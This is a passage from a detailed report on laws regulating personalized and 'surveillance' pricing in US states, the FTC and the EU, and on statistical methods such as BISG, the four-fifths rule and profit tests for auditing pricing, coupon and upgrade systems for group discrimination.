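The law's rule on protected characteristics is stricter. Covered companies may not use data that identify a protected characteristic, directly or by implication, if the effect is to deny a customer an advantage that others receive. This rule covers all consumer goods and services, not only food. In the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act*, the exemptions are in the subsection on higher prices, and the rule on protected characteristics is in a separate subsection. A grocer that used ethnicity to decide who gets a coupon could therefore break the law even if it sent the coupon through its loyalty program. It is less clear whether "by implication" would include a proxy such as a postcode or a browser's language setting.

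Enforcement may be slow because the attorney general must first notify the company, which then has 45 days to correct the violation and avoid a case. Customers cannot sue. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for a repeat violation. The attorney general's office said it needed one more lawyer and a technologist, at about $325,000 a year, but the legislature's analysts were not convinced there would be enough complaints to justify the hires.

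### Other states and cities

Connecticut also restricts personalized grocery prices and requires other businesses to disclose when they personalize prices. New Jersey followed in July 2026 with a grocery ban that covers personal data collected online and through in-store cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). Seattle adopted a wider ban in October.

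The New York City Council voted 44 to 5 on November 12 for its own ban on surveillance pricing. The bill covers businesses generally, online and in stores, and sets fines of up to $1,000 per transaction (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). The council says the bill allows "bona fide" discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent, including loyalty programs and discounts for students and veterans. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote. Under the city charter, a bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days.

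California considered a similar proposal in 2026 but was not among the states with bans that Smalley listed in November. An earlier bill, Assembly Bill 446 of 2025, would have allowed loyalty programs that customers choose to join and discounts with publicly disclosed conditions.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Loyalty discounts | Targeted coupons | Free upgrades and early access |
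|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure law | In force | Notice required if an algorithm uses personal data to set the price | Same | Not covered |
| New York One Fair Price Act | Awaiting the governor | Allowed on public terms | Allowed from purchase history with the seller, but not from browsing or income | Not mentioned |
| Maryland grocery law | In force | Exempt from the price ban | Exempt if promotional | Covered only if the company uses protected characteristics |
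| New York City ban | Passed by the council | Allowed if legitimate and transparent | Same | Not mentioned |
| California | No ban | No special rule | No special rule | Covered by the Unruh Act |

The pricing laws may not cover free upgrades, because a free upgrade is not obviously a price. A lawyer could argue that it is a 100 percent discount on a better seat, but a place in a beta test usually has no price. Nintendo required early buyers of its console to have played for 50 hours. That rule did not change what anyone paid, so it would probably be legal under every pricing law in the table.

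Airlines also have a defense under the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which prevents states from enforcing their own laws on airline prices, routes and services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent-flyer program complained that the airline had devalued their credits for free tickets and upgrades. The Supreme Court held that the act allowed them to sue for breach of contract but not under Illinois's consumer-protection law. Delta could make a strong argument that New York's act does not apply to its fares or its upgrade list, and the same reasoning weakens a claim under California's Unruh Act.

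### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC concedes in its proposed policy statement of August 19, 2026, that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalized pricing outright, as InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) points out. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), the statement treats it as deceptive to personalize a price without saying so when customers would reasonably expect everyone to pay the same. A company should disclose that the price is personal, what the personalization depends on and which kinds of data it uses. Describing a price as "specially selected" would not be enough.

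The statement also covers coupons and loyalty offers. A grocer might mislead members who believe their discounts reflect past purchases when the offers depend on an estimate of their disposable income. Other examples concern people with little choice, such as a hotel guest traveling to a funeral or a rider on the way to a hospital with a life-threatening condition. These resemble the cases that survey respondents and philosophers found most objectionable. But the statement concerns how companies treat individuals, and it would not help an ethnic group that pays more under a fully disclosed rule.

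The statement remains a proposal and creates no new legal duties. The public could comment on it until September 25. The House Oversight Committee (2026) welcomed the proposal in a letter of September 9 and asked for a briefing to help with its own investigation.

On October 28 the FTC ordered JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they use personal data to set prices and, for gig workers, pay. The orders are part of a study under a power that lets the agency collect information without a specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC has not found that any of the nine companies did anything wrong. Smalley reports that they have 45 days to respond, until about December 12. The FTC said it had learned nothing about actual pricing decisions from its 2024 inquiry because it had questioned the suppliers of pricing tools instead of the companies that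 sell to consumers.

If the study did find a problem at an airline, the Department of Transportation would have to act on it, because the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices excludes airlines. The department enforces a similar rule for them.

### Industry's case against the bans

The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, called the One Fair Price Act and a related bill the "No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts". It agrees that companies should not use personal data to charge anyone more than the standard price, but objects that the bills would also prohibit lower prices (*The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts*, 2026). Its examples include a latte drinker named Jake who is offered 100 bonus points if he buys three this week, "we miss you" offers to former customers, birthday discounts, automatic discounts for seniors and personalized grocery coupons. It says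 the grocery coupons save shoppers $20 to $50 a week but cites no source for that figure.

The council was criticizing an earlier draft, and the version that passed addresses many of its criticisms. Companies may now use birthdays, apply a senior discount automatically if they know the customer's age from information she gave them, and advertise discounts to win back lapsed customers. Jake's coffee shop could probably base his challenge on his purchases, if it disclosed the conditions and gave the same offer to everyone who met them. Senate majority leader Andrea Stewart-Cousins told BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in western New York, "We're not trying to capture loyalty programs and legitimate discounts".

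Some discounts would still disappear. If a shopper left a coat in an online cart, the shop could not respond by offering 10 percent off, because that would use browsing data. A delivery app also could not set the size of a discount by combining a customer's neighborhood with her favorite cuisine.

The bans could also hurt people with little money, such as Ben, who could buy his shampoo only if the shop charged him less than Ana. If the shop could identify people like Ben only by estimating their income from data, the New York act would stop it from offering them a lower price. It could still offer a discount to people who show that they receive food assistance, because they identify themselves, but that helps less if many eligible people never apply.

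The argument that bans eliminate discounts assumes that sellers would keep their ordinary prices unchanged. A shop that cannot target its coupons may give the discount to everyone, depending on its mix of regular and occasional customers. Maryland's law is two months old and its exemptions allow most targeted coupons, so its effect on grocery prices will be weak evidence of what a stricter ban would do.

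### European discrimination law

Two European Union directives apply to the sale of goods and services to the public, one from 2000 on racial and ethnic discrimination and one from 2004 on sex discrimination. Both forbid indirect discrimination, so a seller whose rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Customers do not have to prove intent. Once they present facts that suggest discrimination, the seller has to prove that there was none.

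In *CHEZ* (2015), the European Court of Justice applied these rules to a neighborhood. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had mounted electricity meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, and at less than two meters elsewhere. The company said that people in the district tampered with the meters. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter. The court held that she could rely on the directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbors. It told the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company had acted for ethnic reasons and, if not, whether less drastic measures would have prevented the tampering.

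The same reasoning could apply to the coat that costs more in a minority district and to the upgrade list on the imagined flight. On that list, the airline would probably find the priority for passengers on corporate contracts hardest to defend.

These directives do not cover age, disability, religion or sexual orientation in the sale of goods and services. The European Commission proposed a directive to fill the gap in 2008, but the member states never agreed on it. Some national laws go further. Britain's Equality Act 2010, for example, covers all four for most services. Britain also bans insurers from charging loyal customers more, under a separate rule that doesn't depend on protected groups.

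### Disclosure, automated decisions and the AI Act

Since May 28, 2022, online sellers in the European Union have had to tell consumers when they have personalized a price through automated decision-making. The rule does not apply to dynamic pricing. It is weaker than the disclosure the FTC proposes because sellers do not have to reveal what data they used or what other people pay. It also excludes financial services and passenger transport, so it does not cover airlines and ride-hailing companies, which American regulators are now studying.

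The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent, but must usually let the person challenge the result and request human review. It is difficult to show that a price has a significant enough effect. European data-protection authorities have given the example of a price so high that it effectively bars someone from a product. Losing a $5 coupon would be very unlikely to qualify, though the same authorities could object if the company had no lawful basis for collecting the data it used to decide who got the coupon.

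Two rulings of the Court of Justice have strengthened this right. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score can count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. By the same logic, a vendor that scores customers for many sellers might be responsible for its scores, at least if those scores determined who could buy something important. In 2025 the court ruled that a person who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data.

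The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, and companies that make or use such systems have duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The commercial uses on the list include assessing a person's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and making decisions about workers, such as assigning tasks based on their behavior. The list does not include retail prices, coupons, seat upgrades or invitations to test a product. A ride-hailing app's system for allocating trips to drivers can therefore be high-risk while its system for allocating discounts to riders is not. The act also prohibits AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty in a way that distorts people's behavior and is likely to cause them significant harm. Ordinary price differences will rarely meet that standard.

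### What escapes

In his 2020 paper on price discrimination and European law, Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that the ban on indirect discrimination is useful against algorithmic pricing but has serious gaps. People can't complain about a price difference they don't know about. A customer offered a coat for $110 has no reason to suspect that others pay $100, and even a notice that the price is personalized doesn't show how it varies by ethnicity. The justification test is also vague, so a customer who does discover a price difference cannot easily predict whether she would win a case.

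His other objection is that discrimination law does not protect the new classes that software creates, such as people who shop late at night, even if everyone knows that the seller charges them more. Personal-data pricing laws cover some of these cases because they apply regardless of a customer's group. But they would not cover a seller that charges poor districts more without using any individual's data.

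Customers may also be unable to get the evidence they need for a case. In *Meister* (2012), a woman suspected that a German company had twice rejected her job application because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, and she asked for information about the person it had hired. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to it, although a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. The directives on goods and services have similar rules on the burden of proof, so a shopper who asks a retailer what it charges other people would probably be in the same position.

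## How can an allocation system be tested and corrected?

A company that decides who pays what also holds most of the evidence about whether its decisions treat groups unequally, including records of every price it showed and every coupon it sent. But few sellers ask customers about race or disability, so most companies can't compare Black customers with white ones, or blind customers with sighted ones. US lenders generally may not ask about race, except for mortgages, even though the law forbids them to discriminate by race.

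### Estimating race from a name and an address

When data on race and ethnicity are missing, regulators and researchers often estimate them with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two census tables. One shows what share of people with each surname belong to each racial or ethnic group, and the other shows what share of each group lives in each area of the country.

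P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / the sum of the same product over all groups

Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 percent are Black, and a postcode is home to 1 in 10,000 white Americans and 5 in 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for white people and 0.4 × 0.0005 = 0.0002 for Black people. A resident with that surname therefore has a 77 percent chance of being Black (0.0002 / (0.00006 + 0.0002)).

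When a formula estimates race or ethnicity from surname and address, the address can outweigh the name. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the invented example of someone called Washington with a Puerto Rican postcode, whose probability of being Hispanic the formula puts at 90.5 percent. The formula also assumes that, within a racial or ethnic group, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which is false wherever relatives settle near one another.

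In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a method that infers race partly from first names, using data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The method labeled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters white, nearly a third. About 22 percent of the people it labeled Black were white.

Errors in labeling customers by race tend to shrink the measured price gap. Suppose white customers pay $10 on average and Black customers pay $12, a true gap of $2. If a quarter of the customers labeled Black are white, and a tenth of those labeled white are Black, the average is $11.50 for customers labeled Black and $10.20 for those labeled white, so the measured gap is only $1.30.

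The measured price gap can also grow when race is estimated. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when the voters reported their own race, and $3.42 higher when race was estimated, probably because both the estimate and the premium depend on postcode. Testing a chain that sets different prices in different stores would involve the same problem.

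Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) studied small-business lending in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* They found that lenders' approval rate for Black applicants was 1.3 percentage points lower than for others when race was estimated with BISG, but 2.3 points lower when race was identified from applicants' photographs. They also point out that a lender can look better to a regulator by approving more people whose names and addresses BISG associates with Black Americans, whether or not they are Black. A retailer that adjusted its coupons to reduce disparities measured with BISG could similarly look fairer by favoring white customers in mostly Black districts.

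Better methods reduce the error somewhat. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, report that BISG labeled 28 percent of non-white voters white in their test, and that their company's neural-network method cut this to 17.8 percent. They say the estimates are suitable for population totals but should not be used for decisions about individuals. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) instead proposes a statistical correction. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, address and other recorded facts are accounted for, which is plausible for an upgrade list that does not use names.

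### Asking customers or using a third party

LinkedIn asked its US members to report their race voluntarily, and about 6 percent did. Those who answered differ from those who didn't. Badrinarayanan and colleagues at LinkedIn considered correcting for this difference statistically but judged that the results would be too unreliable to guide decisions.

LinkedIn combined the survey with BISG. During a test, one system holds the race estimates and another holds the results of the model under test. They exchange encrypted data, so neither can link a person's race to that person's result. The method adds random noise to the survey answers, which makes it hard to work out any individual's answer. LinkedIn keeps only group totals, and members can opt out.

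A survey too small to measure a price gap can still help a retailer check how often its race estimates are wrong. *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) used demographic information that Uber riders had agreed to share for research. A retailer could ask its customers for the same kind of information, but those who volunteer may not be typical.

Airbnb, the home-rental company, says that an outside partner judges guests' perceived race from their first names and photos, and that the company sees only combined figures. Perceived race makes sense there because hosts also see names and photos. A coupon model receives neither, so a retailer would do better to use customers' self-reported race.

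Surnames don't help a seller identify disabled customers. It can ask customers whether they have a disability, or pay blind and deaf testers to try to claim a discount. The testers would find barriers in an app, but not a ranking that favors people who can travel often.

### Testing an upgrade or coupon model from the inside

A company that has group data, or decent estimates, should first decide whom to compare. For an upgrade list, this might be everyone who asked for an upgrade, everyone on the flight or everyone in the loyalty program. Each choice leaves something out. For example, comparing only people who asked misses anyone the rules kept off the list, such as the Gold member flying with two small children. The company should choose before it sees any results, so that it can't pick the comparison that makes it look best.

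It then calculates the share of each group that received the benefit and the average final price shown to each group, including people who didn't buy. If it has only probabilities for each customer's race, it can count a customer with a 70 percent chance of belonging to group B as 0.7 of a member of B and 0.3 of a member of A.

The best-known test for the results is the four-fifths rule, from hiring guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. The company that upgraded 20 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B falls far below that threshold, since group B's rate is only 25 percent of group A's.

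The rule is easy to apply but crude. When that company left the same big spenders out of a discount, 80 percent of A and 95 percent of B received it. The discount passes with a ratio of 84 percent, although members of A were four times as likely to miss out. The rule also doesn't account for chance. On the imagined flight, women got upgrades half as often as men, but a fair lottery for 12 seats among 40 men and 40 women would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three, so the airline would need to combine many flights. With a million customers in each group, rates of 20 and 17 percent pass the rule, although 30,000 fewer people in one group benefit. The rule is far too lenient for prices, since an average of $100 for one group and $80 for another would pass.

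The next step is to compare customers who match on the factors that justify different treatment. On the imagined flight, 16 men and 8 women had Gold status or higher, and half of each group got an upgrade. If loyalty status is a good reason for an upgrade, the gap disappears. If the only good reason is the fare paid, the gap of 20 to 10 percent may remain. An analyst who adjusts for every variable in the model will always find that a system without a group field treats groups alike, so the adjustment should cover only factors the company can defend, and the company should write down its reason for each. "It predicts profit" is a weak reason for letting a corporate contract rank a passenger above someone who has spent more.

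Finally, the company looks for a rule that earns about as much with a smaller gap. Suppose the spending rule brings in $9,300 of extra profit from 155 upgrades, 15 of them for members of B. Another rule, based on how much of a customer's shopping the company already gets, might bring in $9,200 and give B 31 upgrades. If the company kept the spending rule, it would be accepting the larger gap for $100. It needs random trials to estimate these profits, because past records show only how the people it chose responded. If it compares 100 rules, the best one may have come out ahead by chance, so the company should check that rule on customers it didn't use in the search.

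A rule chosen partly for its effect on groups doesn't need data on each customer's group when it runs. Choosing it still carries some legal risk for a company in the United States, where a customer who loses out might claim the company discriminated intentionally.

### What unequal profit can reveal

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the profit a lender makes from different groups. Suppose two groups borrow at 20 percent for a year, and borrowers who default repay nothing. If 5 percent of the first group default, the lender gets back $114 for each $100 lent. If 8 percent of the second group default, it gets back $110.40. The first group is therefore paying more than its risk warrants, even though both groups are charged the same interest rate.

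Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, applied this test to a US online lending platform whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. Their main data covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and included each borrower's monthly repayments and every variable in the lender's risk model. The platform had estimated borrowers' race with BISG and their sex from first names. Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out.

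| Group | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate | Lender's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White borrowers | 19.4% | 10.7% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

An auditor who compared only prices would have wrongly concluded that the lender penalized Black borrowers and treated men and women fairly. Black borrowers paid more than white borrowers, but the lender earned less from them because the extra interest didn't cover their higher losses. Women paid almost the same as men despite repaying more reliably, so they were overcharged relative to their risk.

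Coots and colleagues checked other explanations for the gaps. A cautious lender wants higher returns on riskier loans, but that caution should have made men and Black borrowers more profitable. Men and Black borrowers might also have been better at shopping around, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted the first loan they asked for, and the gaps remained.

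The most likely cause was the risk model, which used neither race nor sex. The lender withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built their own model from the same variables. It underestimated how often Black borrowers default and overestimated how often women do. Among borrowers charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers also defaulted more often than white ones, and women less often than men, which suggests that the lender's model had the same errors.

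Adding race and sex to the researchers' model corrected the errors. But in a simulation, it lowered approvals by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised their average rate by 0.8 points, while women's approvals rose by 1.5 points. Credit law forbids lenders to use race or sex this way. A lender must therefore choose between ignoring group membership and charging equally risky people the same, unless it finds another variable that corrects the errors.

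The study covers one lender, and its race estimates have the errors described above. The test also can't detect unfair refusals. A lender that turned away half its Black applicants at random and priced loans to the rest fairly would pass.

Coots and colleagues wrote that gaps unrelated to risk could be illegal disparate impact. Federal regulators have since rejected that reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized its proposed rule, stating that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the FTC had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. On October 29 the National Urban League and a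 Massachusetts community-development association sued to overturn the credit rule, as Rouzer (2026) announced for one of the legal groups behind the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. A lender still has a commercial reason to run the test, since a rival could win over the women it overcharges.

### From loans to shops

The profit test adds little to a price comparison when a product costs the same to supply to everyone. If a coat costs a shop $40 and one group pays $110 while another pays $100, the difference in profit is the same as the difference in price. The test is more useful where costs vary. Suppose a store charges $6 for grocery delivery in two districts, but each delivery costs it $3 in one and $5 in the other. The store makes $3 per delivery in the first district and $1 in the second, a difference that comparing prices alone would not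 show.

Total profit per customer is a poor measure, because a group that shops twice as often brings in more without being overcharged. Profit per sale is harder to interpret for shops than for lenders. In a competitive loan market, lenders should earn about the same return from everyone, so a gap suggests an error or discrimination. Shops with market power deliberately take larger margins from people who are willing to pay more, so a gap may reflect that instead. US courts have rejected such "market forces" as an excuse for unequal loan terms, but no general federal rule stops a shop from relying on them.

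Comparing group averages can make a coupon or upgrade system look as if it holds one group to a higher standard when it uses the same cutoff for everyone. Suppose a store sends a coupon to anyone it expects to bring in at least $1 of extra profit. Three recipients in group A bring in $1, $2 and $9, and three in group B bring in $1, $2 and $3. The averages are $4 and $2, although the store used the same cutoff for both groups. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. An auditor should compare the customers who only just qualified, and needs a randomly chosen group of customers who get no coupon to measure the extra profit.

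### What each remedy costs and fixes

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a proxy | Gaps that depend on that variable | Accuracy | Gaps from the remaining variables |
| A limit on price gaps | Unequal average prices | Profit, and higher prices for one group | Unequal access or surplus |
| A lower spending threshold | Exclusion of people just below it | More perks, or a draw among those who qualify | An advantage for people with money |
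| A random reserve | Exclusion of people with thin records | The places of the lowest-ranked winners | Most of the original ranking |
| Public criteria | Hidden or arbitrary rules | Gaming, and less freedom to change the rules | Gaps the published rules produce |
| Disclosure of personal prices | Customers' ignorance | Sales to people who object | The prices themselves |
| Appeal | Wrong records | Staff time | Correct records that reflect unequal chances |

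The company with 155 upgrades could lower the threshold until 350 members of A and 63 of B qualify, then draw 155 names at random. Group B would get about 24 upgrades instead of 15. Or it could give 124 upgrades to the highest-ranked customers and draw the other 31 at random from everyone left, which would give B about 21. A lottery for all 155 would give B about 46. Reserving 31 places for a lottery loses less predicted value than the number suggests, because it displaces only the lowest-ranked customers who would otherwise have been upgraded. The company also learns how customers the model would have rejected respond to an upgrade.

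Limits on price gaps can be too tight. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that forced sellers to charge friends similar prices. In most social networks this led to nearly uniform prices, because each friend's price also had to be close to the prices of their other friends. Chen and colleagues' own software is less restrictive and never uses the protected characteristic to set a price. During training, a second model predicts each customer's group from the software's summary of that customer, and the software adjusts the summary to make the prediction less accurate. A company still needs group data to train such a system, so deleting that data would make training impossible.

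An appeal makes more sense for correcting a customer's profile than for disputing a single $5 coupon. A human review would cost more than the coupon, while an error in the profile, such as the wrong income, could affect hundreds of later offers. But only people who know about the profile will appeal.

Airbnb is one of the few companies that have published measurements of a gap before and after a change. In a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded 91.4 percent of the time and white guests 94.1 percent, according to Fortune (2022). By 2023, Skift reported from Airbnb's figures, the rates were 94.8 and 96.2 percent, so the gap had fallen from 2.7 to 1.4 points. The improvement is smaller when measured by failed requests, since Black guests failed 46 percent more often than white guests in 2021 and 37 percent more often in 2023. Airbnb had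 made it easier for guests to collect reviews, among other changes, but without a comparison group the figures can't show which change helped.

Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing ads on Facebook, Meta built a "Variance Reduction System". The system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who see an ad with those of the audience eligible to see it, then adjusts who sees it next. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, explains that Meta volunteered to include job and credit ads, and suggests asking users which of these ads they want instead of relying on the platform's guesses. An independent reviewer, Guidehouse, confirmed that Meta met its targets for housing ads from May to August 2024. This shows that a large company can monitor a running system for gaps between groups and adjust it, but not that anyone found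 a better home as a result. The race estimates again came from BISG. The Justice Department said court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026.

### What outsiders need

Volunteers with ordinary accounts can find unequal prices, but they can rarely explain them. An outsider testing a loyalty system needs accounts that match in everything except one trait, and building a history of airline spending takes a year and thousands of dollars. Many companies' terms of service also forbid fake accounts. A US federal court held in 2020 that researchers who break those terms don't commit a crime under the main federal hacking law, but a company can still close their accounts or sue.

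Auditors could learn more from logs. For each offer, an auditor needs the time, the price before and after discounts, the inputs, the model version and whether the customer bought. Records of declined offers matter as much as records of sales, because a group that sees high prices may buy less. The auditor also needs to know which customers were in a random test, and needs a trustworthy source of data on customers' group membership.

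Companies seldom volunteer the data needed for such tests. Coots and colleagues got far more than most researchers do, but not the risk score. In July, Lee (2026), the Republican senator who chairs the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, wrote to Uber and Lyft asking whether fares can vary with a rider's battery level, payment method or past refusals of a fare. He also asked whether they run experiments to estimate what riders will pay, and requested the results of any tests for discriminatory effects. He requested models and internal documents but not records of individual fares, which outsiders would need to calculate a gap in fares between groups. The companies could give a partial answer without penalty. The orders that the FTC sent to Uber, Lyft, Delta and six other companies in October 2026 are legally binding, as was the settlement that gave Guidehouse access to Meta's compliance reports.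 In Europe, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers seek data from the largest online platforms, including Amazon's store, but it doesn't cover airlines or ordinary shops.

The companies' objections have some merit. Pricing models are trade secrets that rivals could learn from. Detailed logs can identify customers even without names, as Uber showed when it matched Consumer Reports' volunteers to their accounts. Publishing the rules for spotting bots helps the people who run bots. Auditors can address most of these concerns by working on the company's own computers and publishing only group totals, much as LinkedIn does internally.

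Liability can discourage testing, because a company that finds a gap between groups in its coupon model has created evidence for a lawsuit. US credit rules protect the results of some tests that lenders run on themselves, provided they correct what they find, but the protection doesn't cover statistical analysis of existing loan files. Retailers have no equivalent protection, so a lawyer may well advise them not to test.
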